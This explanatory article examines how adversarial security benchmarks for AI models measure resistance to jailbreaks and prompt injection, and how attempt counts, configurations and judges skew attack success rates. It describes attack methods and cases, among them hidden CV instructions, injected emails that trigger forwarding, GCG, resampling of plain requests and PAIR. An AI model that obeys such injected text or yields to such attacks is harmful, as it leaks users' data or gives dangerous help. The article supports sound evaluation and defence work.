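# How valid are adversarial security benchmarks for AI models? Telling models apart and covering real threats

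## What an adversarial security benchmark is and what it must get right

An adversarial security benchmark is a repeatable test that attacks AI models under stated conditions and scores how well they resist, usually as a percentage. If attackers breach one model in 2% of tests and another in 30%, the first may well be safer to use, but the two numbers alone don't show that. They also depend on who chose the attacks, how many tries each attack got, what safeguards stood between the model and the outside world, and who judged whether an attack had worked. A tester can get both figures from the same model by changing these conditions.

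### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. For example, a developer might train a tutoring model not to give out exam answers. A pupil could then ask for a short play in which a teacher reads the marking scheme aloud. If the model writes the play with the correct answers in it, the pupil has jailbroken the model. Real benchmarks use dangerous requests instead of requests for exam answers.

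Prompt injection exploits the fact that developers who build an application on a language model put their instructions in the same stream of text as the user's words and any outside documents. In a direct prompt injection, the user types something that overrides those instructions. For example, a customer tells an airline's chat assistant to ignore its instructions to discuss only flights and write a poem about cheese, and it does. In an indirect prompt injection, the overriding instructions are hidden in content that an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) reads while working. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to approve it for interview. NIST (2025), the US standards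 agency, distinguishes the two types by who attacks. Direct attacks come from the system's main user, while indirect attacks come from a third party who controls something the model reads, and the main user is often the victim.

David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely. Database software can keep commands and data apart, which let web developers stop an older attack, SQL injection. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If he is right, injection benchmarks measure how well a model resists these attacks, and buyers should not expect any model to be immune.

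### The model and the system around it

Most people use a model through a product in which filters screen inputs and outputs, operators monitor the logs, and permissions limit what the model can access. NIST lists all of these as defences, along with limits on the number of queries per user. It also cautions that a filter that is itself a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

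The harm a breach can do depends on the model's permissions, because an attacker who fools the model gains at most what its tools can do. David C therefore favours a rule he takes from a public exchange between two developers: when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant that reads mail from strangers would then be unable to forward mail. Even if attackers fooled it 30% of the time, they would gain very little, whereas a model that they fool 2% of the time could do real damage if it can send money.

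A public contest gives some idea of how far a system can differ from its model. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which participants sent emails containing injected instructions to a simulated email assistant. To win, an email had to turn up in the assistant's search, get past the defences and trigger the correct tool call. Combining several defences significantly reduced the attacks' success. The attacks that the defences caught also triggered tool calls far more often than the attacks that got past them. In that contest, testing only the model would therefore have drawn attention to the emails that the defences were most likely to stop.

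### The parts of a benchmark

For example, a company might want to test whether its email assistant, which can search an inbox, draft replies and forward messages, will leak private mail.

The tester begins with the attacker's goals. These are part of the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what goals, access and resources they have, and what counts as success. Here the attacker is a stranger who knows the user's address and wants private information. The tester writes fifty goals, such as getting the assistant to forward the user's holiday bookings to an outside address. NIST sorts attackers' aims into disrupting a service, corrupting its output, extracting private information and enabling misuse. It also separates attackers who can only send queries from those who can plant content or alter the model. The invented test covers the extraction of private information through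 planted content, but it does not measure how well the assistant resists jailbreaking by an employee.

The tester then creates the attacks by collecting twenty email templates from published research and fitting each one to each goal. This makes a static attack set, a list fixed before testing and run unchanged on every model. An adaptive attack instead changes in response to the target's defences or earlier replies.

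The tester needs to record the target's full configuration: the model version, the developer's instructions, the filters, the tools, and whether the user must confirm before the assistant sends a message. In this test, the filter is on and the assistant doesn't ask for confirmation. If the tester had turned confirmation on, the same model would probably have looked much better.

The attack budget is the limit on how many attempts or how much time, computation or money the tester may use on a goal or a model. For example, a tester who writes twenty emails for each of fifty goals and sends each email once makes 1,000 attempts.

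A judge (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each attempt succeeded. This is easy in the email test, because a program can check the log for a message to the outside address, but in jailbreak tests the judge has to assess free text. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, formalizes the process. The attacker transforms a harmful request P into a disguised prompt T(P), the model M replies with R = M(T(P)), and the attack succeeds if Judge(R, P) returns "true". The judge sees the reply and the original request P but not the disguised prompt, which may look nothing like what the attacker wanted. The result therefore depends on the judge being right. MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports that the judging model in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark wrongly passed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones, and it considers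 those error rates too high for high-stakes decisions.

Finally, a rule turns outcomes into a score. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 emails succeed and together achieve 15 of the 50 goals. The attackers' success rate is then 2% if counted by attempt and 30% if counted by goal. Testers publish both kinds of figure as an attack success rate (ASR), so readers can't interpret an ASR unless the counting rule is stated.

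Another scoring rule is MLCommons's "Resilience Gap", the drop in a model's share of safe answers under attack. A model that drops from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 points. The gap usefully isolates the effect of the attacks, but it can make a bad model look good. A model that drops from 50% to 45% has a gap of only 5 points, yet it gives more unsafe answers under attack than the first model.

### Reliability and four kinds of validity

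A test is reliable if repeating it on the same model gives nearly the same result. Language models answer with some randomness, so the email test might find 15 vulnerable goals in one run and 11 in the next. Xu and colleagues warn that an attack can have a high success rate and still fail to reproduce consistently. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample ends in 2024 and covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, so the figure reflects the practices security testers inherited more than how they test now.

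A test is valid if it measures what people take it to measure, and a reliable test can still be invalid. If the forwarding tool in the email test were broken, the tester would record no breaches every time they ran it. That result would be consistent, but it wouldn't measure the model's security.

Bean and colleagues define content validity as whether a test's tasks represent all the important aspects of what it should measure. The twenty email templates came from published papers because these were readily available. They include no poisoned attachments or calendar invitations, though a real attacker might well use both. Relying on readily accessible data is common. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of benchmarks drew their items solely from such data, and another 27.0% did so in part. For security tests, content validity in practice means coverage, the extent to which the attacks, targets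 and settings represent those in the threat model.

Convergent validity is the degree to which tests of the same thing agree. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, for example, their scores should show some convergence (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks of the same capability consistently ranked models in similar orders. But correlations among benchmarks that shared the label of refusal, safety detection or bias were often near zero or negative. The paper does not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since "refusal" may cover several distinct behaviours. Either way, a model's good rank on one safety benchmark gives a buyer only weak evidence of how it will rank on another.

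Agreement between benchmarks can also mislead. In a statistical analysis by Desai and colleagues, a shared answer-and-scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Two jailbreak benchmarks that both use a model as judge may therefore agree partly because of the judge. The study covered single-exchange tests and no attacks on agents, so it doesn't show how well injection benchmarks agree with one another.

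A benchmark lacks discriminant validity when its score tracks something other than what it is meant to measure, most often general capability. (Discrimination is a separate property, a test's power to give different scores to models that differ in security.) Desai and colleagues found a clear failure of discriminant validity in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. Its accuracy score ranks models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do, apparently because a model that reasons poorly gives the same wrong answers as a prejudiced one. The email test can fail in a similar way. A model that can't operate the forwarding tool can't forward anything for an attacker either, so it gets an excellent security score. The tester can catch this by checking whether each model can forward messages when asked to for legitimate reasons.

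Buyers care most about predictive validity, which is how well scores forecast outcomes in use. For example, companies that deploy the 2% assistant should lose less mail than companies that deploy the 30% one. Testing this requires records of real incidents tied to particular systems in known configurations, which benchmark designers seldom have. Bean and colleagues found that only 31.2% of the articles they reviewed took even the weaker step of comparing the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

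### Averages and worst cases

All of this applies to exams and personality tests as well. Security adds another difficulty because attackers deliberately look for the failures. A model that solves 98% of a fair sample of accounting problems will probably solve about 98% of similar problems at work, because clients don't search for the other 2% the way attackers would.

Suppose a benchmark runs the same fifty attacks against two models. The first model resists 49 of the attacks every time and falls to the remaining one every time. The second falls to each attack on 30% of tries. The average breach rates are 2% and 30%. However, an attacker who has found the one attack that works on the first model succeeds on every try, while an attacker on the second needs a little over three tries on average. Which model is safer depends on how hard that one attack is to find and how fast word of it spreads,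 which the average breach rate doesn't measure.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) pointed out that even where machines outperform people at a task, an adversary can often alter the inputs slightly and reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. It concluded that robustness to attack is a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance. A benchmark reports an average over attacks that somebody chose in a limited time. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses open to attackers with more time, more resources or more luck. A zero-breach result, in which no attack on a model succeeded, may also miss such weaknesses.

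### Why language models made the problem harder

When researchers attacked image classifiers, every part of a benchmark had a plain definition. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale, the attack succeeded if the classifier named the wrong object, and the score was the classifier's accuracy. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have made each of these parts harder to define.

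For language models, a successful attack is hard to define because nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer. It is also unclear which texts should count as attacks, since any text might be one. A user who pastes in something harmful and asks the model to repeat it has obtained harmful output without exposing a meaningful weakness. Finding the strongest attack is also harder than it was for image classifiers, where mathematical optimisation reliably found worst cases and outperformed people. Optimisation works badly on text, and Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. This is a particular problem for benchmarks because a repeatable test relies on automation, so a low breach rate may mean only that the automated attacks were weak.

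Many models used to judge attacks count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless. A defence that filters its output with a model similar to the judge will get a near-perfect score regardless of how well it protects the model. Testers must also measure helpfulness, because a model that refuses every request is secure but useless. Companies update their commercial models without announcing it, so later testers can't be sure they are attacking the same model. Prompt injection is easier to score because its goal is often a concrete act, such as sending an email, which a program can check. However, the tester must build a realistic office environment for the agent to work in, and every new task costs money.

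This position paper argues from cases and does not measure how much each difficulty distorts scores. It concedes that the old standard, surviving small pixel changes, was necessary but never sufficient for real security. It also considers the objection that the field has merely moved from toy problems to the real one. That seems right, but researchers could compare results on the toy problem, which they so far cannot do on the real one. Others object that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. The 2026 version, retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, grants that this may be true on average but maintains that worst-case security has barely improved.

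The strongest practical objection is that layered defences may reduce failures to a tolerable level even if no model is ever robust. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers protect users. They object that complicated systems whose details are secret are hard to test rigorously, and that an outside tester who sees an attack fail often cannot tell whether the model refused it or a filter happened to block it that day.

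## What an attack success rate measures

In the invented email test, attackers met 15 of the 50 goals, which gives an ASR of 30% by goal. The company that owns the assistant cares less about those 50 goals than about how often attackers would succeed once the assistant is in use, and it treats the 30% as an estimate of that.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), all at Microsoft, turn this idea into a framework in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a threat model. They define a threat model as the success criteria, the attack conditions and a distribution of goals, which describes what attackers want and how often.

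The quantity of interest is then Pr[s(R, P) = 1], where P is a goal drawn from the distribution, R is the system's reply to the attack, and s is an ideal scoring function that returns 1 whenever a reply meets the success criteria. No tester has such a function, and most can't draw goals from the real distribution either, because nobody has a full record of what attackers want. Testers use a judge in place of the ideal function and a list of goals in place of the distribution. The framework doesn't remove that difficulty, but it requires testers to say which attackers and goals their list is supposed to represent.

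A definition of success can be precise but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a tester could define a breach as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". A program could detect such replies without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

### Two requirements for a comparison

The framework sets two requirements for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). Conceptual coherence means the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Measurement validity means each ASR accurately measures its underlying probability.

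Chouldechova and colleagues explain both with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. To conclude that the new treatment is better, doctors have to assume that the patients in the trial resemble future patients and that three-year survival is the right outcome to measure. They might also care about side effects or cost.

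Now suppose the researchers had counted survivors after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the old one. The two figures wouldn't be comparable, even if enrolling more patients made each one more precise. Chouldechova and colleagues find the equivalent mistake in well-cited jailbreak research.

A comparison can be unfair even when both systems go through the same procedure, because a judge may make more mistakes on one system's replies than on the other's. A fair comparison can also use different procedures. For example, a tester comparing toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxic speech but different test material for each language.

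These requirements apply only when comparing rates. Many red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) are looking for examples of failure, and one breach proves that the system can be breached, however many attempts it took.

### One attempt and many attempts

When attack success rates get mixed up like the two-year and three-year figures, the difference is usually in the number of attempts. A one-shot rate is the share of goals the attacker meets in one attempt, and a best-of-K rate is the share the attacker meets in at least one of K attempts.

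Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all K of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times, or (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^K. Small values of p grow quickly:

| Chance of success per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
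|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 54% | 99% | almost 100% |

The last column comes from a real case. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They compared it with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), in which a program searches for a string of characters to add to the request. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

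Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates were measured differently. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues sampled 392 replies per request, 8 at each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. For GCG, the program refined its string over 500 steps, and the researchers then sampled a single reply. So 0.89 is roughly a best-of-392 rate, while 0.31 is a one-shot rate. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would count as a success 98% of the time under the best-of-392 method and 1% of the time under the one-shot method.

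A fairer test would have sampled replies to 392 of the 500 strings that the GCG program produced along the way. Chouldechova and colleagues didn't run that test, so GCG may or may not be the better attack. Comparing the attacks by computation would require reporting how much each one used, which the figures 0.89 and 0.31 don't show. Such a comparison could justify counting only one reply from GCG, because its 500 steps of search use a lot of computation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal numbers of replies don't mean equal computation.

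The formula assumes that p stays fixed, so it doesn't describe an attacker who learns from each refusal. It also assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts can be less varied than they look. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run of a hundred attempts per goal in which the prompt for each goal never changed and the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, was set to 0. The hundred replies could differ only through small irregularities in how the computer batched the requests, so the attacker had little more than one real attempt per goal. The paper recommends that testers report the number of distinct replies for each goal as a share of all attempts.

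### Asking again without a jailbreak

Huang and colleagues had claimed that certain settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the settings or the repeated attempts raised the success rate. They sent the same 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 replies to every request at each of the 49 settings. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, which they had added to the original range, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from making many varied attempts and counting any success. The settings also had some effect of their own on the smaller 7B model, where the one-shot rate rose with temperature too.

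A new jailbreak should therefore work better than repeating the plain request. Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, with about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline was the plain request sent only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on this model, and most scored below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the small difference between 0.83 and 0.88 is not good evidence that the best jailbreak worked better. Repeating the plain request 50 times seems to have worked about as well as the best jailbreak and better than most of the others.

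Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 0.83 figure doesn't show how a current model behaves. But Chouldechova and colleagues used old models to expose a measurement error that doesn't depend on the model's age. The temperature of 2.0 is a more serious worry, since it is far above 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running language models.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.8, sampling 100 replies from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 plain requests. In their main benchmark, these requests had produced no successes on that model without a jailbreak. With 100 replies per request, a language model acting as judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. So the effect still appears at an ordinary temperature. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful replies rare without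 ruling them out. They leave open how many of the extra successes were incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted.

The judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real breaches do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would report a breach on about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if the model never gave a harmful reply.

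### What an average hides

A one-shot rate is an average over goals, and some goals are much harder to meet than others. Suppose two email assistants each have a one-shot rate of 10% on fifty goals. Each attack on the first has a 10% chance of success, whatever the goal. Attacks on the second always succeed for five goals and always fail for the other 45. After ten attempts at each goal, attackers would on average have met about 65% of the goals against the first assistant but only 10% against the second. After fifty attempts, they would have met above 99% against the first and still 10% against the second.

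Something similar happened with Llama 2 13B as the temperature rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded began to do so occasionally. The one-shot average stayed roughly the same because these changes offset each other. But 1 − (1 − p)^K rises steeply as p moves away from zero, so the new occasional successes raised the best-of-49 rate.

Putting an average one-shot rate into the formula therefore overestimates the best-of-K rate when goals differ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an example from the security firm Gray Swan, whose prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every goal had carried the same 4.7% chance, the formula would give about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for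 a hundred. Some goals must have been much harder than others, or many later attempts must have been too similar to earlier ones to raise the success rate much.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this pattern across 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, that chance shrank much more slowly for most models, because a few requests with tiny success rates kept failing long after the others had succeeded. Llama 3 8B was the exception, because every request succeeded against it within the budget of attempts.

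This matters to testers who want to know what would happen after 1,000 attempts but can't make that many. They will tend to get too low an answer if they make 100 attempts at each goal, estimate p for each one, apply the formula goal by goal and average the results. If all 100 attempts at a goal fail, its estimated p is zero, so the calculation assumes that every further attempt would fail too.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a Beta distribution to the success rates across goals. This distribution allows for goals whose success rate is very small but above zero. Under this model, the share of goals still unmet after a large number of attempts N shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means that many goals have success rates close to zero and take many attempts to meet.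 With an α of 0.5, for example, it takes a hundred times as many attempts to cut the unmet share to a tenth.

In one test by Feng and colleagues on GPT-4.1-mini, attackers met 92.6% of goals within 1,000 attempts. Using data from 100 attempts per goal, the shortcut predicted 77.2% and the fitted curve predicted 89.4%. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 12.0 percentage points for the shortcut and 1.7 for the fitted curve. Feng and colleagues caution that a fitted curve applies only to the goals, attack, model and judge used to produce it, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit a new one.

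### "Harmful" requests that break no policy

So far we have assumed that the requests on a tester's list are harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to cover 16 categories of forbidden use drawn from the policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Sent once with no jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B. In certain categories, including adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%. Rates this high mean that either the models were remarkably unsafe or something was wrong with the requests.

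Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. Some in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps or an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. No reasonable reading of the companies' policies forbids a model from answering these.

Chu and colleagues reported a jailbreak success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests in the political category, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten of these requests with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

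Much of the problem was the wording. Most of the ten requests are worded as questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as draft policy proposals for a candidate. A model that says it can and asks which policies the candidate supports hasn't produced any campaign material. Llama 3 responded to that request by asking for more information. Other requests are for advice on running a campaign, and whether advice counts as "facilitating" a forbidden activity is debatable. The researchers made these judgments themselves and published a detailed check of only ten requests, so their review doesn't establish what share of the 160 is invalid.

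Invalid requests distort comparisons between models most when the models treat them differently. Suppose 30 of the 100 requests in a test break no policy. A model that answers those 30 and refuses the other 70 gets an attack success rate of 30%. A model that refuses all 100 gets 0% and looks safer, but the only difference is that it also refuses the 30 harmless requests.

The same problem affects the resampling result. Chouldechova and colleagues got their 0.83 with Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, so some of the answers counted as successes were presumably ones that Llama 2 was free to give. Nguyen and colleagues mostly used blunt demands for help with serious crimes, so their rise from 0% to 50% is better evidence that repetition alone can get harmful help out of a model.

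Comparing attack success rates across categories of harm is risky even if every request is valid, because testers rarely try to make the categories equally difficult. The adult content requests might be much easier for a model to handle safely than the hate speech requests. The comparison makes more sense if the requests resemble what people send to the system. A higher rate in one category then means that users who make such requests get harmful answers more often.

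### What to state before comparing two rates

Before comparing two ASRs, a reader needs to know the goals, attempts, configuration, aggregation and judge behind each of them.

Testers should publish their attack goals, or at least say where the goals came from and which policy a successful attack would break. Chouldechova and colleagues could check the political requests only because Chu and colleagues had published them.

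People who repeat an attack success rate can easily leave out the number of attempts. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models, includes a test of indirect prompt injection. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on it, at 94.3%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes this figure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* calls it an attack success rate and omits the 15. If all goals were equally hard, 94.3% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 17% for a single attempt.

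Comparing success rates measured over different numbers of attempts can reverse a conclusion. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. At equal numbers of attempts, attackers succeeded less than half as often against the new model. But comparing the old model's one-attempt rate with the new model's 15-attempt rate would make the new model seem four times as easy to attack.

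Not all developers publish enough to avoid this mistake. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies. Anthropic gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one injection benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. Google and Meta showed no results for repeated attempts.

The same model can also have very different ASRs in different configurations. According to VentureBeat, one prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Adding safeguards cut the 78.6% figure to 57.1%.

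A single setting can greatly change a model's attack success rate. Cisco, which sells security products, found that attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Switching on the model's reasoning mode roughly halved that rate. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that Cisco's researchers found no such difference on any public benchmark or model card they reviewed.

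Aggregation is the rule that turns many outcomes into one rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request to another, with three sets of instructions. Against the model Mistral-7B, the best single version had an ASR of 69%, but at least one of the three versions succeeded on 88% of the goals. The 69% figure suits an attacker who has to commit to one version, and the 88% figure one who can try all three. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that jailbreak papers have used the name "Top-1" for both kinds of rate, so a paper that uses the name also needs to define it.

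They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method. The choice of judge can change a result as much as the number of attempts does. Nguyen and colleagues measured an ASR of 50% on a set of replies from Llama 2. The same replies gave 80% with a second judge and 100% with a third, which counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success.

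## How a breach is judged

Nguyen and colleagues' three judges reached such different rates on the same Llama 2 replies because each defined a breach differently.

### From refusal phrases to action logs

The cheapest judge is a program that searches each reply for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and records a breach if it finds none. This program would wrongly record a refusal if the tutoring model that shouldn't give out exam answers wrote "I'm sorry, I shouldn't say this, but the answer is 12", and would wrongly record a breach if the model replied with gibberish.

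A model judge reads the whole reply. It may be a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers or a general chat model with grading instructions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared both types on 596 replies that people had already labelled. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. For three chat models, that share was 6% to 19%, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. Swapping one chat model for another could therefore change a published attack success rate about tenfold.

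Gao also added harmless framing around harmful replies without changing the harmful text, and the chat models reversed their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. A single refusal sentence at the start accounted for much of this, reversing 39% to 88% of verdicts. So a judge that reads the whole reply can make the same mistake as a program that searches for "I'm sorry".

A rubric makes the judge's task more specific by listing what a harmful answer would have to contain. For the tutoring model, the list might include the final answer and the marks for each step. The judge will miss any harmful content that the rubric's writer didn't think of, and someone has to write a new rubric for every goal. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, rate rubrics written by people as the highest-quality method but say it doesn't scale.

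Human judges are the usual standard for checking all of these methods, but they need the right expertise. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that most people can't tell whether a bomb design is any good. Even an expert who can tell doesn't know how good the same model's design would have been without its safety training.

When the target is an agent, a program can check what the agent did. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 28 use fixed rules or programmed checks, 7 use a model judge, 4 combine methods and 1 uses human rubrics. Programmed checks are reliable, but they find only what the programmer anticipated. In the email test, a program that searches the log for messages to an outside address would miss an assistant that pasted the holiday bookings into a shared calendar.

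Testers also have to decide how far an attack must get before it counts. According to Li and colleagues, the InjecAgent benchmark records a breach when the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool, while AgentHarm checks whether the agent completed the harmful task. The same behaviour could therefore be a breach on InjecAgent and a failed attack on AgentHarm. Whether the tools are real also matters. In ToolEmu, a language model simulates the tools, and human reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures it identified to be real-world risks.

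### Models that answer safely instead of refusing

A model can be safe without refusing. If a pupil asks for the answer to question 4, the tutoring model might explain the method using a different problem, which helps the pupil without giving the answer. A program that searches for refusal phrases would record this reply as a breach because it contains none.

A model judge can make this mistake too, since the reply is polite, detailed and on the right topic. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on defending models that take audio input, compared a model judge with human labels on 500 replies. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, because it assessed them by their topic rather than their content. A developer that replaced blunt refusals with safe, helpful answers could therefore see its model's ASR rise, even though attackers got nothing more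 than before.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, designed a judge to deal with this problem. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe how a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, gives each reply three scores from 0 to 1:

- Compliance is how fully the reply helps with the harmful request. The reply must score at least 0.75.
- Relevance is how well the reply addresses the attacker's original goal. The reply must again score at least 0.75.
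- Rubric coverage is the share of listed harmful details that the reply contains. Here the reply must score at least 0.5.

The judge records a breach only if the reply passes all three. The relevance score excludes replies that are harmful but useless to this attacker. For example, a jailbreak may garble a request so badly that the model gives instructions for a different crime.

The judge relies mainly on the rubric to separate safe answers from harmful ones. To write each rubric, FAR.AI collected ten replies from a DeepSeek model that it had jailbroken, discarded those that didn't comply enough, and extracted the key information from the rest. It then sorted this information into harmful and harmless topics, and the judge counts only the harmful ones. In the tutoring example, an explanation of the method would be a harmless topic and the final answer a harmful one, so a reply that explained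 the method perfectly without giving the final answer would score zero. FAR.AI set the threshold at half because its rubrics deliberately list more details than a single harmful answer needs.

The main weakness of this approach is that each rubric depends on what one model said. A stronger model that solved the problem differently might give an answer with few of the listed details. A reply could also earn credit for repeating the DeepSeek model's mistakes. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they don't directly check whether the answers are accurate.

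### How judge errors change the score

A judge can miss a real breach or record one that didn't happen, and both errors affect the ASR. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real breaches that the judge records as breaches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other replies that the judge records as breaches.

Suppose a tester collects N replies, and the true breach rate is α. There are αN real breaches, and the judge will on average record TPR × αN of them. The remaining (1 − α)N replies are not breaches, but the judge will record FPR × (1 − α)N of them anyway. Adding these together and dividing by N gives:

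Expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so its expected ASR is α. The formula applies to one attempt per goal and assumes the judge's error rates are the same for all of a model's replies.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how a judge can make two equally secure systems look different. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the expected ASR is 0.46 for the first and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. It misses more breaches of the first system and raises more false alarms about the second, which would be hidden if only its overall accuracy were reported.

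Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A judge's errors can also vary by attack. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request may produce more confused, made-up replies. Some judges count these as breaches, which would make the attacks look more effective than they are.

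False positives matter most when a model is rarely breached. Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02 scores two models whose true breach rates are 1% and 4%.

| | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Real breaches in 1,000 replies | 10 | 40 |
| Real breaches the judge records | 9 | 36 |
| False alarms | about 20 | about 19 |
| Recorded ASR | 2.9% | 5.5% |

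The worse model's true ASR is four times the better model's, but its recorded ASR is less than twice as high. More than two-thirds of the breaches recorded for the better model are errors. If its developer cut the true ASR to zero, the recorded ASR would drop only from 2.9% to 2%.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

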